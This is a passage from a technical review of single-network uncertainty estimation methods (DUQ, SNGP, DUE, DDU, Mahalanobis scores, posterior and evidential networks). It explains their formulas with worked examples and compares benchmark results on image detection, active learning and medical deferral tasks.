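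The penalty mattered much more on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the unfamiliar data. Without it, DUQ's AUROC was 86.1%, below a softmax network's 90.6%. The penalty raised it to 92.7%, close to the 93.3% of a five-network ensemble, but lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. The researchers chose the penalty strength at which DUQ's certainty best separated its correct predictions from its mistakes, which required no unfamiliar images.

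DUQ predicts faster than an ensemble of five softmax networks but saves hardly any time in training. One training epoch on CIFAR-10 took 21 seconds for a single softmax network, 105 seconds for the ensemble, and 103 seconds for DUQ with the penalty. At prediction time, DUQ was 25% slower than the single network and about four times faster than the ensemble.

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a ResNet-50 at first failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, probably because of the gradient penalty. The researchers replaced the penalty with spectral normalisation, started from a pretrained feature extractor, and eventually trained the whole network with carefully chosen settings. In one comparison, DUQ then had an AUROC of 88.7 ± 6.3% on SVHN, and an ensemble had 82.9 ± 0.9%. DUQ also can't do regression,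 because its loss requires classes.

### SNGP: a Gaussian process on the features

A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model of an unknown function. Before seeing any data, it treats the function's value at every input as a Gaussian variable, here with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and it assumes that nearby inputs have similar values. Liu and colleagues place such a process on a network's features $h$, with the correlation

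$$k(h,h')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h-h'\|^2}{2}\right).$$

Suppose there is one training example and the noise variance is 0.1. The remaining variance at distance $r$ from the example is $1-e^{-r^2}/1.1$, which is 0.09 at the example, 0.67 at $r=1$, and 0.98 at $r=2$. It can't exceed the prior variance of 1, because data can only reduce it. Inputs at distances of 5 and 500 therefore have practically the same variance, so this variance can't be used to rank one as more unfamiliar than the other.

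An exact Gaussian process needs the correlation between every pair of training examples, or 2.5 billion numbers for the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, and the time to invert that matrix grows with the cube of the number of examples. SNGP instead uses $D=1{,}024$ random Fourier features,

$$\phi(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos\big(W h(x)+b\big),$$

where the entries of $W$ are random draws from a bell curve, those of $b$ are random angles, and neither changes during training. The product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ approximates the correlation. To see why, multiply two of the cosines. Averaging over the random angle leaves $\cos(w\cdot(h-h'))$, and averaging this over a Gaussian $w$ gives $\exp(-\|h-h'\|^2/2)$.

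The score for class $k$ is then $\phi(x)\cdot\beta_k$, which is an ordinary linear layer with weights $\beta_k$ on top of the random features. The network trains in the usual way. In the last pass through the data, it also computes a Laplace approximation, a bell curve around the trained weights with covariance $\Sigma_k$:

$$\Sigma_k^{-1}=I+\sum_i p_{i,k}(1-p_{i,k})\,\phi_i\phi_i^{\top},\qquad v_k(x)=\phi(x)^{\top}\Sigma_k\,\phi(x).$$

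The identity matrix $I$ comes from the prior, and each training example $i$ adds information in the direction of its own features. A new input keeps its prior variance of about 1 if its features point in a direction that no training example covers.

The factor $p(1-p)$ makes this variance depend on more than distance. If 100 training examples have the same features as a new input and the network assigns the class a probability of 50% for all of them, the variance is $1/(1+25)$, or about 0.04. If the network assigns 99% instead, each example reduces the variance much less, and the variance is about 0.50. That is 13 times as large, although the input is equally close to the training data in both cases.

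Storing one covariance matrix per class would also require about a billion numbers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) describes a version of SNGP that uses a single matrix for all classes and omits the factor $p(1-p)$.

### From variance to a flatter prediction

In the original version, SNGP drew ten random sets of class scores from the bell curve and averaged their softmax probabilities. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, replaced the sampling with a mean-field formula, which performed similarly:

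$$p(y\mid x)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z(x)}{\sqrt{1+\lambda v(x)}}\right),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\pi}{8}.$$

Here $z(x)$ contains the average class scores. Dividing them all by the same number brings the probabilities closer together without changing which class has the highest probability.

With class scores of 3 and 0, the top class has a probability of 95.3% if the variance is zero. At a variance of 1, the probability falls only to 92.7%, so the prediction would stay confident if the variance could not exceed 1. At a variance of 20, it falls to 73%. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply the variance by an adjustable factor and choose the value that gives the lowest log loss on held-out familiar data. The factor hardly affects detection, since scaling all variances equally doesn't change their order. The average class scores also approach zero far from the data, which moves the prediction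 towards equal probabilities for all classes.

Liu and colleagues justify equal probabilities with a worst-case argument. Outside the training domain, the true label could be anything. A two-class forecaster who says 90% risks a log loss of 2.30 if the other class turns out to be right, while one who says 50% loses 0.69 in either case. The best worst-case forecast is therefore

$$p(y\mid x)=p_{\text{learned}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{familiar})+p_{\text{uniform}}(y)\,P(\text{unfamiliar}).$$

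The argument assumes that the unfamiliar data are the worst possible case. The paper notes that a pickup truck shown to a classifier trained to recognise trucks is a milder case, where it still makes sense to give some classes a higher probability than others.

### Why SNGP returns one mixed score

This forecast combines both kinds of uncertainty by design. An ambiguous training image and an image far from the training data can both get a probability of 50%, and neither the forecast's entropy nor its highest probability distinguishes them.

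SNGP computes a variance before it makes a prediction, which is the natural estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In toy problems with two classes, Liu and colleagues found that this variance rose with distance from the training data, while a score based on the final probabilities also reflected the boundary between the classes. They suggested that the variance might be the better measure.

For detection on real images, they instead used the Dempster–Shafer score, which for $K$ classes is

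$$u(x)=\frac{K}{K+\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}.$$

Class scores of (0, 0) and (5, 5) both give each class a probability of 50%, but $u$ is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.007 for the second. In the later experiments on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 98.4% on SVHN with $u$, compared with 96.0% with the highest probability. The size of the class scores therefore contained information about familiarity that softmax removed. But log loss is the same for (0, 0) and (5, 5), so training doesn't ensure that a familiar ambiguous image gets the larger scores.

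Using entropies to split SNGP's uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts would require keeping the random sets of class scores separate instead of averaging them. Each set gives one predictive distribution, and together these form a second-order distribution from which mutual information can be computed. *probly* (2026) describes an implementation that draws 100 such sets to estimate uncertainty.

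The samples also have to reflect the covariance between classes, because softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Suppose two class scores each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If they are independent, their difference has a variance of 2 and the mutual information is 0.154 nats. If their correlation is 0.9, the variance of the difference falls to 0.2 and the mutual information to 0.023 nats.

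Neither the formula for $\Sigma_k$ nor the single-matrix version includes covariance between classes, which can make the epistemic estimate too high near the data. For 100 training examples with identical features, half from each of two classes, the per-class formula gives the difference between the class scores a variance of 0.077. The full Laplace approximation, which includes the covariance, gives 0.039 and lowers the mutual information from about 0.010 nats to 0.005. Far from the data, both methods give a variance of 2, so leaving out the covariance narrows the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

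Even a full covariance would cover only uncertainty about the output weights. Every sample uses the same features, so SNGP omits the epistemic uncertainty from the different solutions a network could have reached, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* points out.

A version of SNGP called hetSNGP models the noise explicitly by adding a random deviation to each class's value. The size of the deviation represents noise that varies with the input (*Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction*, 2026). In a benchmark in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), the epistemic estimates of an SNGP with such a noise model correlated at 0.65 with the reference measure of epistemic uncertainty, compared with 0.38 for a network with a Gaussian process layer but no spectral normalisation. The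 two methods also have different output layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the normalisation.

### SNGP's results

The original experiments compared SNGP with an ensemble of ten networks. When trained on CIFAR-10, SNGP was better at detecting unfamiliar images. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.990 on SVHN and 0.905 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.964 and 0.888 for the ensemble. On familiar images, the ensemble was more accurate (96.6% against 95.9%) and better calibrated. SNGP and the ensemble had almost the same AUROC for detecting requests that a chatbot didn't support (96.9% and 96.4%), while an ordinary BERT had 89.7%.

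SNGP was five to six times faster than the ensemble at prediction, but slower than a single ordinary network. The table gives the time per input in milliseconds.

| Task | Ordinary network | SNGP | DUQ | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 38.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 42.1 |
| Chatbot requests (BERT) | 10.4 | 17.4 | 15.6 | 84.5 |

In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues repeated the image experiments and scored each input by its highest class probability. The next table gives the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

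| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.8% | 2.8% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| Gaussian process layer only | 95.8% | 1.7% | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| SNGP | 95.7% | 1.7% | 96.0% | 90.2% |
| Ensemble of ten | 96.4% | 1.1% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| Ensemble of ten SNGPs | 96.4% | 0.9% | 96.7% | 92.0% |

SNGP was still better than the ensemble at detecting house numbers, but the ensemble was now better on CIFAR-100. Removing spectral normalisation made no clear difference, although it had made detection worse in the 2020 experiments. On ImageNet, the network with only the new output layer was again close to SNGP. Its accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 76.1% for SNGP, and its calibration error was 1.7%, compared with 1.3%. The output layer therefore accounts for most of SNGP's advantage on images. Spectral normalisation helped more with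 the chatbot requests, but both papers report the same results for them, so they don't provide a second test.

Combining SNGPs in an ensemble gave the best result in every column. One would expect this if the Gaussian process measures distance from the data and the ensemble adds uncertainty about the features. However, ensembling removes the computational advantage of using a single network.

### DUE: inducing points

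In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues objected that SNGP's variance can disappear where there are no data. A model with 1,024 random features has only 1,024 weights per class, and enough examples from anywhere will determine them all. The random features also give distant inputs a correlation that is typically about 0.03 away from zero, so every training example constrains the prediction a little everywhere. In a one-dimensional regression problem with a gap in the data, SNGP was very uncertain in the gap after 1,000 training points, but after a million its uncertainty there was as small as it was among the data.

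DUE keeps the exact correlation function and summarises the training set with $m$ inducing points. These are artificial inputs in feature space, and training learns their positions and a Gaussian distribution over the function's values $u$ at them. Predictions depend on the training data only through these values. With one inducing point, where the function's value has variance $s$, the variance at distance $r$ is

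$$v(r)=1-e^{-r^2}(1-s).$$

If $s$ is 0.1, the variance is 0.1 at the inducing point, 0.67 at a distance of 1, and approaches 1 far away. More training data can reduce $s$, but not the variance in places that no inducing point covers.

The method is variational, which means that it chooses the best approximation from a convenient family. It adjusts the feature extractor, the inducing points and the distribution $q(u)$ together to maximise

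$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y\mid f)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\big),$$

where $f$ contains the function's values at the training inputs and $p(u)$ is the prior. The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises moving away from the prior. The cost grows with $m^2N$ for $N$ training examples, instead of $N^3$.

Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, and adding more changed neither accuracy nor log loss significantly. To initialise the points, DUE clusters the features of a random part of the training set. One pass through the data took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for a softmax network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared the methods using the same Wide ResNet:

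| Method | Relative runtime | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 1× | 96.2% | 93.2% |
| DUQ | 3.5× | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| SNGP | 1× | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| DUE | 1× | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Ensemble of five | 5× | 96.6% | 96.7% |

DUE came closer to the ensemble than the other single networks did, but with somewhat lower accuracy. The choice of score may matter as much as the choice of method. This comparison used predictive entropy for every method except DUQ and found 94.0% for SNGP, whereas SNGP's designers reported 96.0% with the highest probability and 98.4% with the Dempster–Shafer score. The training settings may also differ.

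For classification, DUE has one independent Gaussian process per class and passes their values through softmax, so its predictive entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, as SNGP's does. For regression, the variance of the Gaussian process is the epistemic part, and a learned noise variance is the aleatoric part. In the published model, this noise variance is the same for every input, so the aleatoric estimate can't show which inputs have noisier outcomes.

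### Deferring uncertain treatment decisions

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUE for regression on a medical benchmark with about 750 records from the Infant Health and Development Program. The task was to predict how much a treatment would change each individual's outcome. DUE predicts the outcome with and without the treatment and uses the variance of the difference as its uncertainty. A patient unlike anyone who received the treatment should have a high variance, so the system would refer the case to an expert.

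The table shows the typical error on the cases that remained after the system referred others, chosen either at random or by uncertainty. In the shifted version, the test patients differed more from the training patients.

| Method | 10% referred: random | 10% referred: uncertain | Shifted, 50% referred: random | Shifted, 50% referred: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
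| Ensemble of five | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |

Referring the most uncertain tenth of the patients instead of a random tenth reduced DUE's error by 47% and the ensemble's by 33%. On the shifted data, the reductions were 36% and 32%. DUE was also five times faster to train and run. Its predictions were more accurate to begin with, so part of its lead over the ensemble does not come from its uncertainty estimates.

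### Later uses

SNGP is still in use, especially for medical images. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports that an SNGP trained on white blood cells or amyloid plaques gave higher entropy to images from other datasets. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) uses SNGP to distinguish lung cancer subtypes on tissue slides. It describes the output as data uncertainty, a common name for aleatoric uncertainty, but explains it by distances between features, which usually indicate epistemic uncertainty. The two are easy to confuse when a single score mixes them.

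Transformers, the architecture behind BERT and other language models, are also built from residual blocks, so SNGP can be added to them with little change. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) includes SNGP as a baseline for newer methods that put a Gaussian process inside the transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input. SNGP is simpler to add because it only changes the final layer and normalises the weights of the earlier layers, but its estimate omits any uncertainty about the attention layers.

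## Using feature density for epistemic and softmax for aleatoric uncertainty

For classification, SNGP and DUE produce one score that mixes noise with unfamiliarity. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which Mukhoti and colleagues released in 2021 and published in final form in 2023, instead computes two scores using a single network. The softmax layer estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and a separate model of the training features estimates epistemic uncertainty.

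### The method step by step

DDU starts with a classifier trained on log loss in the usual way. The network has residual connections and spectral normalisation, which are meant to limit feature collapse. After training, one more pass through the training set collects the features $z$ of every example. For each class $c$, the algorithm computes their mean $\mu_c$, their covariance $\Sigma_c$, and the class's share of the examples $\pi_c$. These numbers define one Gaussian per class, and the weighted sum of the Gaussians is the feature density:

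$$q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c).$$

Fitting the Gaussians requires no further training and no examples of unfamiliar inputs. A new input then passes through the network once. A low density at its features indicates high epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of its softmax output estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose a network has two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Cats form a cluster centred at (−2, 0) and dogs form one at (2, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The classes are equally common, and the output layer has learned the correct log-odds for "dog" over "cat", $4z_1$.

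| Input | Features | Log density | Softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | (−2, 0) | −2.5 | 0.003 |
| Blurry animal, cat or dog | (0, 0) | −3.8 | 0.693 |
| Page of handwriting | (8, 0) | −20.5 | 0.000 |
| Photograph of a car | (0, 8) | −35.8 | 0.693 |

The density separates the two animals from the other inputs, but it hardly distinguishes the ordinary cat from the blurry animal. The entropy does distinguish them. But for the handwriting and the car, the entropy depends only on where their features happen to fall relative to the boundary.

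DDU therefore checks the density first. It treats a density as low if it falls below a threshold set from the training data, such as the density that 99% of training examples exceed. If the density is low, the method reports high epistemic uncertainty and ignores the softmax entropy; otherwise, the user can read the entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. Density and entropy have no common scale, so they don't add up to a total as the parts of an ensemble's entropy do.

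### Why the entropy needs a familiar input

Mukhoti and colleagues use ensembles to explain why a single network's entropy is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two networks each assign 50% probability to one of two classes on an ambiguous but familiar image, and assign that class 99% and 1% on an unfamiliar image. The ensemble's predictive entropy is the same for both images, but a user with only one of the networks would see an almost certain prediction for the unfamiliar image.

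They prove in general that if two inputs have the same predictive entropy and the ensemble disagrees more about one of them, at least one member has lower entropy on that input than on the other. The better an ensemble's disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, the less a user can rely on a single member's entropy.

The entropy split also explains why predictive entropy often detects unfamiliar images well in benchmarks, even though it measures total uncertainty. Popular datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain few ambiguous images, so aleatoric uncertainty is usually low. When total uncertainty is high, nearly all of it must therefore be epistemic.

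One could also drop the softmax layer and calculate class probabilities from the Gaussians with Bayes' rule. Mukhoti and colleagues advise against this because the Gaussians that best describe the features generally aren't the ones that best predict the labels. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussians were almost as accurate as the softmax layer (95.9% against 96.0%), but their calibration error was 4.1%, compared with 2.2% for the softmax layer. Temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by a constant chosen on held-out data, reduced the softmax layer's calibration error to 0.85%. It doesn't affect the density, so the epistemic score stays the same.

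### Dirty-MNIST

Clean benchmarks can't show whether a method confuses ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones, so Mukhoti and colleagues made Dirty-MNIST, which is half ordinary MNIST and half ambiguous images. They made the ambiguous images by using a generative network to blend pairs of handwritten digits, such as a 4 and a 9, and drew several labels for each blend from the predictions of an ensemble of digit classifiers.

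They trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST and used the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST as unfamiliar inputs. LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and VGG-16 both lack residual connections. The table gives the AUROC for telling clothing from digits.

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18, spectral normalisation | 83.0% | 99.9% |

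All three networks gave the blended digits higher entropy than the clear ones, as an aleatoric score should. On clothing, the entropy could take any value and overlapped heavily with that of the blended digits. Entropy still separated clothing from the familiar images with an AUROC of about 84%, but this was helped by the clear digits, which made up half of the familiar images and were easy to tell from clothing because of their low entropy.

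With the ResNet-18, the density separated clothing from digits almost perfectly but could not separate blended digits from clear ones, so the softmax score was also needed. The weaker results for LeNet and VGG-16 suggest that the density's usefulness depends on the quality of the features, although the networks differ in more than the constraint.

The way Dirty-MNIST was built makes the two kinds of uncertainty easier to separate than they might be on other data. The researchers removed blends on which the ensemble of classifiers had high mutual information, because many of these were junk. The remaining images are ambiguous in ways the classifiers already recognised. Real data also contain images that are both ambiguous and unusual, such as a poor scan of a rare disease. A low feature density would make DDU ignore the softmax entropy of these images, even if their ambiguity is real.

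### More training data

As the training set grows, epistemic uncertainty should fall and aleatoric uncertainty should stay the same. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on increasing shares of two datasets and averaged both scores over the test images. They also trained ensembles of five networks for comparison.

| Training data | Softmax entropy | Log density | Ensemble's mutual information |
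|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.74 | −270 trillion | 0.048 |
| 2% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.66 | −79 trillion | 0.045 |
| 10% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.83 | −1,279 | 0.029 |
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | −1,715 | 0.457 |
| 20% of CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | −1,290 | 0.225 |
| All of CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | −325 | 0.048 |

As expected, the density rose with more data, while the entropy varied without a clear trend. But the enormous jump in density on Dirty-MNIST probably has a technical cause, so it is weak evidence of how much the network had learned about digits. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, and 2% of Dirty-MNIST contains only about 240 images per class. A covariance estimated from fewer examples than features has zero variance in some directions, so even a tiny deviation in those directions gives a density near zero. With 10% of the data, there are about 1,200 images per class, and the problem disappears.

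Mukhoti and colleagues also report that negative log density correlates strongly with the ensemble's mutual information, at 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST and 0.96 on CIFAR-10. Each correlation can be reproduced from the three averages in the table, so it shows that both measures fell as the amount of data grew, but not that they agree about which images are uncertain.

Feature density also differs conceptually from epistemic uncertainty. A density integrates to one regardless of the number of examples, so if the features and their distribution stayed the same, a million training images would give the same density as ten thousand, even though the larger set would provide far more information about the labels. The density also does not measure how consistent the labels near an input are or whether the network's prediction there is accurate.

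### Choosing examples to label

Active learning gives a more practical test, because an algorithm that treats aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic wastes labels on noisy examples. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and repeatedly added the five that a score ranked as most uncertain. The next table gives the number of labels needed for 90% accuracy.

| Score | Labels needed |
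|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 245 |
| Predictive entropy, ensemble of three | 185 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 160 |
| Mutual information, ensemble of three | 155 |

DDU needed almost as few labels as mutual information and trained one network per round instead of three.

The gaps were larger when the pool contained 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 blended ones. With 240 labels, DDU reached 70% accuracy, while softmax entropy never got above about 50%. DDU and the ensemble's mutual information clearly beat SNGP, DUQ and the density of a VGG-16. DDU also beat the ensemble's predictive entropy, and its lead grew with more labels.

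These results support using density in active learning, but they don't fully explain why it worked. Blended and clear digits had overlapping densities in the earlier experiment, and an algorithm that ignored ambiguity would pick about 60 blended digits for every clear one. Selecting by density may have avoided this because the density changes as images join the training set, so blends similar to those already labelled no longer look unfamiliar. The plotted comparison doesn't include a random-selection baseline, which would have shown how much the density contributed.

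### The Wide ResNet comparison

The best-known results for DDU come from Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Mukhoti and colleagues averaged them over 25 runs. The last three columns give the AUROC for each set of unfamiliar images.

| Method | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.0% | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
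| SNGP | 96.0% | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| DDU | 96.0% | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Five networks, predictive entropy | 96.6% | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |
| Five networks, mutual information | 96.6% | 97.2% | 91.3% | 90.9% |

At the time, this was a strong result for a single network. DDU matched or beat the ensemble on SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, while the ensemble's predictive entropy led on CIFAR-100. The ensemble was still more accurate.

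However, a difference of a few points isn't enough reason to choose one method over another. The same kind of ensemble scored a point lower on SVHN in the DUE experiments. SNGP's Dempster–Shafer score, which this comparison didn't use, did better in its designers' tests than DDU does here.

DDU's advantage over the ensemble also depends on the architecture. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, DDU's AUROC on the Wide ResNet was 87.5%, eight points higher than that of the ensemble's predictive entropy. On DenseNet-121, a network that passes each layer's output to all later layers in a block, DDU reached 88.4% and the ensemble 88.3%.

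Mukhoti and colleagues also fitted the Gaussians to features from a network trained as an SNGP. Scoring inputs by the resulting density instead of SNGP's own score raised the AUROC on SVHN from 94.0% to 96.5% but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 91.1% to 90.0%. A simple density can therefore replace the Gaussian process on some tests but not all.

The published ImageNet results changed between versions of the paper. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-O, a set of objects outside the training classes, chosen because a standard classifier was wrongly confident about them. In the 2022 version, Mukhoti and colleagues reported an AUROC of 59.4% for DDU with a ResNet-50, compared with 55.5% for the mutual information of three networks. In the 2023 version, the figures are 71.3% and 62.4%, which increases DDU's lead from 3.9 to 8.9 percentage points.

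DDU's speed is clearest in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. On the Pascal VOC photographs, DDU took 264 milliseconds per pass, about the same as an ordinary network, while an ensemble of three took 876 and MC dropout with five passes took 1,577. All four segmented the images about equally well. Mukhoti and colleagues treated each pixel as a data point and fitted one Gaussian per class. In their examples, softmax entropy was high along object edges, where it is unclear which side a pixel belongs to. In one photograph the network misclassified a whole region, and only the density marked all of it as uncertain.

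### Later tests

Later work gives DDU mixed support. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) tests spectral normalisation on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It changed an ordinary softmax network's AUROC on SVHN from 94.5% to 94.1% and made little difference to the paper's own method, an ensemble of output layers. This agrees with DDU's own results and makes it more plausible that one could add an uncertainty score to a residual network somebody else has trained.

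DDU's results were less favourable in an application to particle accelerators, where physicists need to predict which starting positions let a particle keep circulating. In *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction*, DDU predicted this stable region well in the configurations shown, but in one of them it gave unexpectedly high uncertainty inside the region. The uncertainty from a variant of SNGP marked the region's boundary instead. The paper proposes that variant, so the comparison isn't neutral.

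*probly*, a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes DDU with the same two scores, so the method remains a standard baseline. But success at detecting unfamiliar inputs is only limited evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty well. When Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on images with repeated human labels, the ranking by detection differed largely from the ranking by regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best possible predictor. Density has a natural advantage in detection because the ideal detector is a ratio of densities. If unfamiliar inputs were spread evenly over the feature space, low feature density would be the ideal score.

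### The older Mahalanobis score

DDU simplifies a method that Kimin Lee and colleagues published in 2018. They also fitted a Gaussian to each class's features, but with one covariance $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The score is based on the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre,

$$\min_c\;(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c),$$

which measures distance relative to the spread in each direction. If the features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a point 10 units from the centre has a squared distance of 1 in the wide direction and 100 in the narrow one.

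According to Mukhoti and colleagues, the older method needed three additions to get competitive results: slightly altering each input before scoring it, combining scores from several layers, and tuning on examples of unfamiliar data. The last is the most awkward, because users rarely know in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like. DDU drops all three and relies on the constrained feature extractor instead.

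DDU also gives each class its own covariance. Suppose cats form a tight cluster with a standard deviation of 0.5 on some feature, and dogs form a loose one with a standard deviation of 2. A single standard deviation shared by both classes would be about 1.46. A point 2 units from the cat centre, on the side away from the dogs, is 1.4 standard deviations away using the shared value, but 4 using the cats' own.

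| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Shared covariance | One per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 82.5% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 68.9% | 83.1% |

Using a separate covariance for each class helped much with images that resemble the training data, but a shared covariance did better on house numbers. Separate covariances also need more data. The Wide ResNet has 640 features, while CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so each covariance is singular, as on the small samples of Dirty-MNIST. An implementation has to add a small amount to the diagonal before it can compute a density.

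### Posterior networks: from density to counts

A posterior network also measures feature density but uses it to build a second-order distribution. For classification this is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a likelihood to every possible set of class probabilities. Its parameters $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$ act like counts of observed labels. With two classes, parameters of (1, 1) make every probability equally likely, as for the untested coin.

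The network predicts class probabilities $p_k(x)$ and converts the density at the input's features into a number of imaginary observations $n(x)$, for example by multiplying it by a fixed budget. A Bayesian update then adds these observations to the prior:

$$\alpha_k = 1 + n(x)\,p_k(x).$$

Suppose the network predicts 80% for the first class. If the density at the input counts as ten observations, the parameters are $1+8=9$ and $1+2=3$. The posterior is the same as for a coin that landed heads eight times in ten tosses, and the forecast is $9/12$, or 75%. The table shows how the result changes with the density.

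| Observations $n(x)$ | Parameters | Forecast | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 50% | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 10 | (9, 3) | 75% | 0.523 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | (801, 201) | 80% | 0.501 | 0.0005 |

Far from the training data, the posterior network's forecast returns to 50%, whereas DDU's softmax layer might still give 99%, so the user has to check the density. The posterior network also expresses both kinds of uncertainty in nats, so they add up to the predictive entropy.

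Converting density to counts is delicate because densities in high-dimensional spaces vary enormously. A difference of 10 in log density multiplies the count by about 22,000, so an input can easily be assigned a huge number of observations or practically none. Charpentier and colleagues found that NatPN, a posterior network, benefited from a normalisation layer that keeps the features in a fixed region, which they attribute to the difficulty of fitting densities in high-dimensional spaces. More feature dimensions improved its predictions, but too many could make training unstable and worsen detection.

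They also found that training the density model together with the feature extractor generally worked better than adding it to a fixed, pretrained extractor. DDU uses a fixed extractor, but they tested only NatPN and DUE. After ImageNet pretraining and further training on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 with NatPN had an average detection score of 89.1% with the epistemic estimate and 85.0% with the total. The epistemic estimate also did better with a small transformer (90.2% against 85.9%), but the total did better with a ResNet-18 (87.5% against 81.8%).

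The number of observations in the prior made little difference to NatPN's results. This is unsurprising for detection, since changing the prior equally for every input doesn't affect how the inputs rank by evidence.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network also outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, but it has no density model. Its output layer produces the counts directly, and the network has to learn when they should be large or small by minimising a loss. Bengs and colleagues (2022) argue that this does not recover epistemic uncertainty, and Jürgens and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion after testing evidential methods.

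A short calculation shows the difficulty. A natural loss for a second-order distribution $Q$ and an observed label $y$ is the average log loss over the class probabilities $p$ that $Q$ considers possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\big[-\log p_y\big].$$

For the parameters (9, 3), this loss is 0.302 if the first class occurs and 1.520 if the second does. A spike at the same average forecast of 75% has losses of 0.288 and 1.386. The spike has the lower loss whichever class occurs because the negative logarithm is convex. Training therefore favours a distribution with no epistemic uncertainty, however few examples there are.

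Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm doesn't help, because the loss then depends only on the average forecast. The pairs (9, 3) and (900, 300) therefore get the same loss, although the second represents a hundred times as much evidence.

A designer can add a term that rewards spread. Let $f_k$ be the frequency of class $k$ among the labels at an input, and let $\lambda$ set the strength of the reward. The network then minimises

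$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\Big[-\sum_k f_k\log p_k\Big]-\lambda H(Q).$$

The best solution is a Dirichlet with parameters $1+f_k/\lambda$. For label frequencies of 80% and 20% and $\lambda=0.1$, this again gives (9, 3). The number of imaginary observations is $1/\lambda=10$, whether the training set contains ten real observations at that input or ten million. An exact Bayesian update would count the reward for spread once for all the observations together, so the evidence would grow with their number. Adding the reward to every training example removes this dependence.

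This calculation treats each input separately. A real network shares its weights across inputs, so rare inputs may end up with smaller counts than common ones, and the counts could still rank inputs usefully. Even then, the designer's choice of $\lambda$ largely determines the size of the counts. Where there are no training examples, the loss doesn't constrain the counts at all, just as log loss doesn't constrain an ordinary softmax output there.

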